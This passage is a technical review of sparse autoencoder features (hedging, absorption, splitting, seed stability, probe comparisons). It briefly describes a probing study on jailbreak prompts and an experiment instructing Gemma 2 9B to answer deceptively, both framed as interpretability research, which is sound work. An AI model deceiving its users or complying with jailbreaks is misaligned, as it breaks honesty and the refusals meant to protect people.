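Nested training can also make features too broad by causing hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) says that hedging occurs when an SAE is too narrow to give correlated concepts their own features, so it mixes them. Hedging comes from the pressure to reduce reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to use few features.

Now suppose the SAE has only one feature for the same parent and child. If the feature detects and writes only the parent's direction **u**, the squared error is 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1 when the child is also present. The average error is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

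Now tilt the feature towards the child's direction **v**, so that its encoder and decoder both point along **u** + 0.24**v**, scaled to length 1. The error rises from 0 to about 0.05 when the parent occurs alone but falls from 1 to about 0.55 when both are present:

$$0.20\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.55\approx 0.038$$

The tilted feature has a lower average error, although it represents neither concept correctly. In the SAE the researchers trained on such data, the child's share of the feature was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 in this calculation. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so tilting the feature does not make it fire more often.

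The same pair of concepts can therefore produce opposite errors, depending on the number of features available:

| Input | Activation of an accurate parent feature | With absorption (two features) | With hedging (one feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Parent and child | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

Hedging causes no misses in this example. But if the child sometimes occurs alone, a feature with this tilt also fires weakly on those inputs, which lowers its specificity. A strong sparsity penalty can then prevent hedging, because the tilt makes the feature fire more often. If the two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature takes on a negative component of the second concept, and a stronger penalty does not help.

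To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder should lose that concept's direction. Absorption would not cause this loss, because it leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. Hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer features, but still occurred at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to fire on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature whose decoder lost the most of that direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to stylesheets.

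Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption tends to increase hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same problem because their inner levels are narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest weighting the loss at each level separately. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the parent feature's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount, so the right weights could cancel the two. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level left almost no error.

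For Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with five levels, giving each level a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, these SAEs did better than standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, and absorption stayed low. But no single weight could balance every pair of concepts, even in toy models. Some features in a Matryoshka SAE may therefore be too broad while others still have gaps. This makes a closed gap better evidence when the new feature also has high specificity.

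### Newer designs against absorption

Several newer designs build on Matryoshka SAEs, but their absorption scores are hard to compare. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether a training objective based on text order made absorption worse. Temporal SAEs averaged 0.24 ± 0.16 and Matryoshka SAEs 0.22 ± 0.16, so there was no clear difference. That Matryoshka score is far from the 0.05 that Bussmann and colleagues reported, which suggests that scores from different studies are not comparable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks based on language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart.

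Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find general features worth protecting. They trained seven Matryoshka SAEs in sequence, each time keeping the features that contributed most to the model's predictions and freezing their encoder directions for the next round. They then trained new SAEs around the 197 features selected in both of the last two rounds. The new SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs of the same width (about 65,000). In the main version, the 197 features do not count towards the limit on active features, which removes much of the training pressure to silence them. A version that counted them showed similar trends, but the comparison covers only one layer of one model.

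Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach in *Tree SAE*. They assign specific features to general ones during training and set a specific feature's activation to zero unless its general feature also fires, which makes full absorption between an assigned pair impossible. They report that Tree SAEs match or beat earlier designs on absorption at many scales.

A rule like this could also make a feature look broader than the concept it represents. In one Tree SAE, a feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly wherever a political feature fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", though the two features shared no meaning. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether both features' decoder directions resemble a probe for the specific concept. The political feature failed this test, while features for narrower kinds of time words passed.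 When the design forces features to fire together, a general feature's firing on cases it would otherwise miss is little evidence about the network unless its decoder direction is also relevant to those cases.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, leave the features free to fire separately and instead add a penalty that takes a whole batch of inputs into account. For each of two features, it squares the activations across the batch, adds them up and takes the square root. It then adds the two results. Suppose a batch of 100 inputs contains the parent alone 20 times and the parent with the child 5 times:

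| Penalty | Faithful features | Absorbed features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations | 20 + 5 × 2 = 30 | 20 + 5 × √2 ≈ 27.1 |
| New penalty for the pair | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

The new penalty, unlike the usual one, is lower without absorption than with it. The full method multiplies this penalty by the squared similarity of the two decoder directions, so the penalty has little effect on unrelated features. The proof that the penalty discourages absorption does not cover mild cases. In this example, the penalty for the pair is lowest when a third of the parent's contribution has moved to the child's feature, and it rises beyond that point. In SAEs with 65,536 features, 88.1% of 4,555 pairs with absorption were past the corresponding point. Jin and colleagues report that the full method reduces absorption and splitting without making reconstruction worse.

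There is less evidence about concepts other than spelling. The absorption scores for Matryoshka SAEs and for the temporal, distilled and tree designs all come from tests on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also applied the absorption test to families of concepts, using SAEs for GPT-2.

Other studies tested whether features detect broader concepts, without measuring absorption. Bussmann and colleagues selected the most relevant feature for each of 35 tasks involving professions, sentiment, languages, code and news topics. Features from Matryoshka SAEs did best at low L0. Chanin and colleagues tested single features on parts of speech and found that their reweighted Matryoshka SAEs did better than both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. These results suggest that nested training helps with more than spelling, but they do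 not show whether the remaining misses come from absorption or from the network's own concepts.

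## When one broad feature becomes several narrow ones

A feature can also miss examples of a concept because it reliably detects one subconcept while other features detect the rest. The best evidence for this is feature splitting, where several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one feature from a smaller SAE.

### How features split

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same small language model. In the smallest SAE, one feature fired most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose. The largest had separate features for different kinds of technical writing, and each made different words more likely to come next.

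| Feature | SAE width | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "The" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The SAEs learned only from activations, not from the model's predictions, so the different predictions are independent evidence that the narrower features correspond to distinctions the model makes. If a researcher labeled the algebra feature "mathematical prose", the feature would miss most of the mathematics in the test set, but only because the label was too broad.

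Sometimes the narrower concept is hard to see. The 512-feature SAE had one feature for base64-encoded data, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The 4,096-feature SAE had three that together seemed to cover the same tokens. One fired more on letters and another on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. When they decoded the strongest examples for all three features, only those for the third contained readable text. Someone who had tested this feature on base64 in general would probably have called it unreliable, although its misses followed a rule that was visible only after decoding the strings.

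In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature from the SAE with 1 million features became two features in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also found a nearby group of earthquake features in the two larger SAEs that had no counterpart in the smallest, so a wider SAE can add new features as well as divide old ones. Bricken and colleagues noted that splitting does not follow a simple tree, because features at one width can both split and merge to form those at the next.

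Some evidence suggests that networks learn subconcepts even when their training labels name only the broad concept. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, studied networks that learn to recognise labelled concepts and then use them for a further prediction. They trained SAEs on a network's internal representation of one concept at a time and found interpretable subconcepts that had not been labelled in training. For example, a network that learned "contains vegetables" might also represent "contains onions". To find subconcepts of this kind, they trained the SAE only on inputs in which the network had detected the broad concept. The result therefore shows that the finer information was available, but not that an ordinary SAE would divide the concept the same way.

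### Adding features to a probe one at a time

Chanin and colleagues looked for splitting automatically by testing whether several features together detect a concept much better than one. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on all the SAE's features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They ranked the features by weight size and trained a new probe on the top feature alone, then on the top two, and so on up to 15. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They chose this threshold after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

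In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the probe for tokens that start with L scored much higher with two features than with one, while the probe for N barely improved. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 fires on those that start with a capital "L". Under the label "starts with L", each feature would miss many tokens, but those misses disappear if the label specifies the case. Such splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

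The threshold excludes small subconcepts. If a feature has no false alarms and its sensitivity is *s*, its F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.95, the score is already 0.974, so a second feature that perfectly detected the remaining 5% of tokens would raise it by only 0.026 and would not count as splitting. This helps the test separate splitting from absorption, since a feature for the single word "short" adds very little to a probe for S.

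Cao and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption by whether a general feature remains. In splitting, an SAE might have features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting the lesser problem, because a researcher can easily identify the split features and may even prefer them to a single broad one. Identifying them is easy for letters, because a program can list every correct answer. For a concept such as neuroscience, a probe would first need reliable labels for the whole concept, including the parts nobody has thought to look for.

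### Groups that cover a concept together

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that the features they studied in Claude 3 Sonnet might miss some examples because other features fire on them instead. They compared this with the earlier one-layer model, where one Arabic script feature missed the definite article "al-" and another fired on it. Likewise, the feature that fires near the word "brain" could fire on examples that the "brain sciences" feature misses. Such complementary features seemed especially specific in the wider SAE.

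They also looked for groups more systematically. For each concept, they took the 50 features that fired in the largest number of relevant snippets and plotted which of them were active in each snippet. The active cells formed vertical bands, which suggested that the snippets fell into several types that the model represents very differently. If each feature had missed snippets at random, the chart would have looked speckled.

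However, the bands do not show that the types are subconcepts, because snippets can also differ in style. Features that detect the style of research articles or forum posts would produce bands without detecting any part of neuroscience. The researchers chose these features by how often they fired, so some may have had little to do with the concept. Showing that a group of features covers a concept would require a label for each feature that predicts when it fires on new text, and few misses and false alarms from the group as a whole.

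Turner and colleagues wrote that if an SAE represents the network faithfully and interpretably, a combination of interpretable features should account for every clear instance of a concept. The groups in this study did not meet that standard, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they were "unable to fully do that here".

### Which subconcepts get a feature

A concept's frequency in the training text strongly affects whether it gets its own feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for features for particular people and places by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase that named each one, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". The paper took the five most active features at the last token and had the model write a label for each. A person then judged whether any label specifically indicated the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists would count only if it added something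 like "especially Richard Feynman".

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the SAE with 34 million features. A detector for London boroughs built from all the borough features would therefore miss many boroughs that the model knows.

The researchers then measured the effect of frequency on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 examples of each. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually did not. Larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. Width alone is a poor guide to how rare, because many features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Counting only the live features, meaning those that did fire, the researchers found roughly the same relationship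 in all three SAEs:

$$\text{frequency at which half of concepts have a feature}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

The SAEs had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. In the largest, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion live features. Anthropic's Chris Olah noted that the company's SAEs had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood could have at least a hundred such places, and suggested that the rarest features might be effectively impossible to find.

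Frequency can therefore determine where a group of features has gaps. If a broad feature splits, its common subconcepts are likely to get features of their own, while its rare ones may not, even if the network treats them all alike. It is unclear whether frequency matters because of the SAE's training or the network's, since both used very similar text. The frequency counts were also approximate, because a search for the element "lead", for example, also finds the verb.

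A concept without its own feature can still be present in the SAE's reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with a feature for places in New York state. A researcher therefore has to check combinations of features before concluding that an SAE has lost a concept.

### Real subconcepts or combinations of simpler parts

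The New York example also raises the question of whether the narrowest features are the basic ones. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would be closely related, and a smaller SAE would merge them into broader, less precise features. On this view, the broad "mathematical prose" feature is a summary of narrower features, and the algebra feature is closer to what the model uses.

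Alternatively, the narrow features may be composites. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. An SAE could learn these six directions and use two features for a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". With three more features, it could learn all nine combinations and use only one per input. Sparse training favours the nine combinations, even if colour and shape are independent, because it rewards using fewer features per input, which is also why it favours absorption.

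Both accounts predict that a wide SAE will contain clusters of related narrow features, so finding such a cluster doesn't show which is right. They differ on what it means when the "blue square" feature misses a blue circle. "Blue" is too broad a label for the feature in both cases. But if the feature is a composite, the network has a direction for "blue" that is present in both inputs, and the SAE has failed to give it a feature. A narrower label would then describe the feature correctly without showing that the network has this direction.

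Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether wide SAEs contain such composites. They first compared SAEs of different widths by stitching, which inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked the feature's information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. In that case, the researchers can replace the old features with the related ones from the larger SAE.

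Testing every combination would take too long, so a GPT-2 feature counted as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE of 768 features. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where it fired, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE had no feature for this kind of information, so an old feature's failure to fire cannot account for it.

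Some of the remaining features closely resembled several features in the smaller SAE, which fits the composite account. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally long, "blue square" would have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both, just enough to count as a counterpart of each.

To take such features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that learns to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. They used 2,304 meta-features to describe the 49,152 features of a GPT-2 SAE, averaging four per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-features for a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary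 SAE of similar width, which suggests that the large SAE had combined concepts that a smaller one represents separately.

The decompositions are informative but incomplete. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the remaining 45% could be specific to Einstein. In another test, a language model read descriptions of a feature's meta-features and had to pick the feature's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options came from random features, so matching the general topic would often have been enough.

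A composite decoder direction also does not show that the feature fires on the wrong inputs. The Einstein feature may be an excellent detector of Einstein and still add "scientist", "German" and "starts with E" to the reconstruction, just as the feature for "short" added the first letter of its word. But if the Einstein feature supplies the "scientist" direction, a general "scientist" feature is less needed for the reconstruction and may not fire on Einstein. Leask and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they were unsure whether any unique set of basic features exists.

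### Whether general features come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such a set does exist. In their theory, a network builds each representation from a few basic features, which they call atomic. An SAE with a suitable L0 learns the most common atomic features first, and a wider SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. A sufficiently wide SAE should therefore have features for both a general concept and its subconcepts. Features that mix concepts should be most common in small SAEs, whereas Leask and colleagues expected more of them in large ones.

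The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of the decoder directions for one model and 69% for the other had a close match in every larger SAE. Comparing when features fire, instead of their directions, gave figures of 60% and 66%. The widest SAE for one model contained 114,762 pairs of features in which one appeared to be more general than the other. For example, it had a feature for music, one for jazz and one for John Coltrane. Splitting therefore does not always remove the broad feature.

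For inputs beginning with "a", the researchers found a general feature that was damaged at intermediate SAE widths and recovered at larger ones. The table shows how often the best feature for "a" fired on each of four kinds of input in two of the narrower SAEs.

| Input begins with | 512 features | 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| "ah" | 100% | 100% |
| "ab" | 96% | 24% |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% |

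The wider SAE also had a feature that fired on 87% of inputs beginning with "ab". Its decoder direction was mostly "ab" but included some of the general "a" direction. At the largest widths, the general feature's F1 score rose again.

Width may not have caused this recovery. The SAEs with up to 4,096 features could use 32 features per input, while the two widest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared, and they concluded that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit. So a broad feature's misses at intermediate widths do not necessarily mean that the network divides the concept there.

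The theory also depends on an assumption about how strongly concepts are active. Let the parent's direction **u** have strength *p* and the child's direction **v** have strength *c*. Absorption rewrites their sum as

$$p\,\mathbf{u}+c\,\mathbf{v}=(p-c)\,\mathbf{u}+c\,(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})$$

Under perfect absorption, the parent's feature has activation *p* − *c*, which is negative whenever the child is more strongly active than the parent. Peng and colleagues assume that this can happen. Since an SAE does not allow negative activations, perfect absorption is then impossible. If a parent in a real network is always at least as active as its child, this argument does not rule out perfect absorption.

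The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental result. If a concept's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only with the square root of the SAE's width, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations. The experiments used vectors for whole texts, so their figures may not hold for SAEs trained on a language model's individual tokens.

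Peng and colleagues describe a feature in a 4,096-feature SAE that fired both on the word "transform" and on questions about the Transformers toy and film franchise. They described its direction as a mixture of features from their widest SAE, one of which fired specifically on the franchise. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, describing features from a large SAE as mixtures of a smaller set. Directions can often be written as combinations of other directions, so neither decomposition alone shows which set is basic. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that sometimes neither set is basic, because an SAE can split a single multidimensional concept, such as the months of the year, into many narrow features.

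### Training again from a different starting point

If a narrow feature reflects a real distinction in the network, we might expect it to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs for a small model, Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, but started from different random weights. They matched features across the two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as shared only if both matchings produced it and its similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

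Only 42% of the features were shared. SAEs for the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their features when they were wider or had more features active at once.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The closest feature in the other SAE, trained with a different seed, fired on short character sequences inside longer words. The legal feature looks like a good detector of a narrow subconcept, yet the other SAE had no close equivalent. A convincing narrow label is therefore not enough to show that the network itself divides the concept in the same way.

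Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 96 GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and also required the encoder directions to match.

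Unstable features fired less often than stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. But unstable features from different seeds lay in much the same region of activation space, which suggests that the SAEs often captured the same information but divided it differently among their features.

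An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. The researchers placed 80 true features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Many sets of directions can describe the points in a plane, so SAEs with different seeds learned different ones. Features in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost always. When a narrow feature fails to reappear, its content may therefore still be in the new SAE, divided among features with different boundaries. The experiment shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it applies to every unstable feature in a real model.

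### What a recurring feature shows

Recurrence is good evidence that a feature is more than an accident of the SAE's starting weights. It also seems to depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of features that recurred fell sharply. The features of these SAEs could still get high scores for their labels, so those scores would not have shown that the network had learned nothing.

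A feature that recurs across seeds can still be a product of SAE training. The SAEs being compared all have the same loss, so if that loss rewards a composite or absorbed feature, it does so for every seed. Agreement also depends on the training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to SAE training that makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, even though the network is the same. It also attributes the apparent stability of another design, archetypal SAEs, to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind started all the Gemma Scope SAEs from the same seed.

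Most of these comparisons also provide little evidence about misses, because they match features by decoder direction. After absorption, a general feature can keep the correct decoder direction even though it fails to fire on some examples, so it could recur in every SAE and miss different examples in each.

Comparing when features fire is better, but the usual correlation threshold is loose. Suppose a rare feature always fires at the same strength, and its counterpart in a larger SAE fires on half of those inputs and no others. The correlation between them is about √0.5, or 0.71. That passes the 0.7 threshold Peng and colleagues used, so a general feature could lose half its cases to narrower ones and still count as persistent.

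A more direct test of a subconcept would compare the misses across SAEs. For the "brain sciences" feature, researchers could check whether SAEs with other seeds, widths and L0s also have a feature that fires on neuroscience books and courses but not on nerve growth. If the boundary differed between SAEs, it would probably be a product of the SAE. If it were consistent, the case for a subconcept would be much stronger, though researchers would still have to show that the network treats the two kinds of passage differently.

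## Comparing a feature with what the network represents and uses

Researchers can test how the network handles examples of the broad concept that don't activate the feature. First, they train a linear probe for the broad concept and check whether it detects these examples. Then they check whether later layers respond to them in the same way as to examples that do activate the feature.

Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires on requests about weapons but not on requests about fraud. A researcher could train a probe to tell weapons requests from harmless ones, then test it on fraud. The training data should not include fraud, because a probe trained on both kinds could add up two unrelated directions. Chanin built artificial tests around a similar possibility, that a network represents "is the letter L" only as "capital L or lowercase L". If the probe detects fraud without being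 trained on it, the two kinds of request probably share a direction. The researcher could then check whether the model refuses both, and whether removing that direction makes it refuse both less often.

| Does the probe catch the misses? | Does the network respond to hits and misses alike? | Reading this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network has the broad concept, and the feature detects it poorly |
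| Yes | No | The network has the broad information but also separates the hits from the misses, so the feature may track a subconcept |
| No | Yes | Unclear: the probe may have failed, or the network may reach the same response in different ways |
| No | No | The network does not group the hits with the misses, so the label is probably too broad |

The word "short" belongs in the first row because the probe detected its first letter and the ablations showed that the model used that information. Most other studies include only one of the two tests.

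### What probes find that features miss

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared features with probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained five standard kinds of classifier, including linear probes, on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. They also trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, which are linear probes that use only the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. An SAE probe did best on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

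On eight tasks, the researchers also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them. Linear probes generally performed better than SAE probes on the changed inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase, and none of the translations into 15 languages activated it as strongly as the English. The feature may detect the English phrase very well even though it is a poor detector of living rooms.

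*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a discussion of these results, notes that they fit the idea that SAEs capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones researchers want. It also includes the objection that the study used the same layer for every task. A concept might need only a few features at another layer, and using the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than one that uses all the activations.

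A probe can also fail on the same cases as a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied whether Gemma 2 represents a question as answerable. The researchers trained a linear probe and found the best single features using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset. On other SQuAD questions, these features were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%.

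Results on other datasets were uneven. Several features and the probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable ones contained an undefined variable. A few features also worked on questions about a celebrity's age, where the unanswerable version named an unknown person, but the probe did badly. An earlier layer had features that worked on some of the other datasets, but they were not the ones selected using SQuAD. Combining features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

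If a feature chosen on SQuAD fails on celebrity questions, the probe therefore gives little reason to attribute the failure to the SAE. The network may represent several kinds of answerability but no general one. Or the probe may have learned cues specific to SQuAD, in which case its own failure is weak evidence about the network.

The harmful-intent experiment by Smith and colleagues gives a clearer result. They trained a linear probe on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The probe still had an AUC of 0.999, so a single direction could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in forms absent from its training data.

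The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Their AUC was 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. The SAE had therefore lost some information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, so a better label for an existing feature would not fully solve the problem.

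In other cases, the information is spread over many features. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared probes and features in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The best single feature had a lower F1 score than a probe for two common shapes within proteins, helices (0.73 against 0.85) and strands (0.51 against 0.82). But a probe that used all the features recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1 in the same part of the model. Splitting or absorption could produce this result, but it rules out an SAE that had discarded the information.

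A probe can be expected to outperform a single feature. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, while no single feature passed the study's tests for it. The probe was trained on the correct answers and could combine all 256 dimensions of the activations.

A group of features can match a concept by chance, and this is more likely in a wider SAE because there are more combinations to choose from. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), groups matched the labelled attributes of birds in photographs better than single features did. But the scores of an untrained SAE also rose steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096. A group that covers a concept well is therefore convincing only if it clearly beats a group from an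 untrained SAE of the same width.

### A probe inherits its labels

A probe learns to reproduce its training labels, including their mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Its AUC was only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, but many of the sentences where it differed from the labels were ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

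This single feature was considerably more accurate than the linear probe on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, but the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set. The feature's advantage on those sentences does not show that it detects grammar better, because a probe that has learned to match the original labels will tend to repeat their errors, so the subset favours a classifier that fits the labels less closely. The linear probe also helped to find wrong labels, since most of the sentences that it classified as ungrammatical but that were labelled grammatical really were ungrammatical.

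Labels can also be correct but correlate with something irrelevant. Another feature separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. The linear probe had learned the same cue. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark detector, because only their harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

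The network's concept may also differ slightly from the one in the dataset. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, a commenter used the name "schmarmful intent" for a concept that agrees with the benchmark's harmful intent on nearly every prompt. A feature could detect the network's version perfectly and still lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's version. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of the benchmark's labels. Sam Marks argued in the same discussion that even an SAE with perfect features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, and that the experiment therefore did not test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap between the SAE and the probe would have been acceptable, but that a large one implied the SAE had failed to find the right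 concepts.

### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can also read information that the network never uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two established checks. In the first, researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe does well, it can memorise individual words, so its success on the real concept may mean little. In the second, they remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the network's performance changes.

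In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the second idea to SAE features. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe to read truth from its activations. They ranked the features by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

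Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, at 12% for the shared features and 9% for the probe-only features. Features that match a probe may therefore have little effect on what the model does, so a probe's success on cases the feature misses is not enough to show that the feature has failed to detect something the network uses.

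Removing a direction can mislead in the other way. If **w** is the probe's direction, with length 1, the test replaces each activation **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a target's direction hurt performance more than removing any of 200 random directions with similar variance, but information about the target sometimes remained. So if a model still refuses fraud requests after researchers remove the "harmful requests" direction, it may be using another direction that represents the same concept.

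### Removing a feature and switching it on

Researchers can also intervene on the feature itself. This gives evidence that its firing pattern cannot, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be one of the network's outputs for the activation **x**. Choose a direction **z** at right angles to every difference between the activations that researchers have observed, and let $\mathbf{x}_1$ be any one of those activations. Now define a second function:

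$$G(\mathbf{x})=F(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{z}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1)$$

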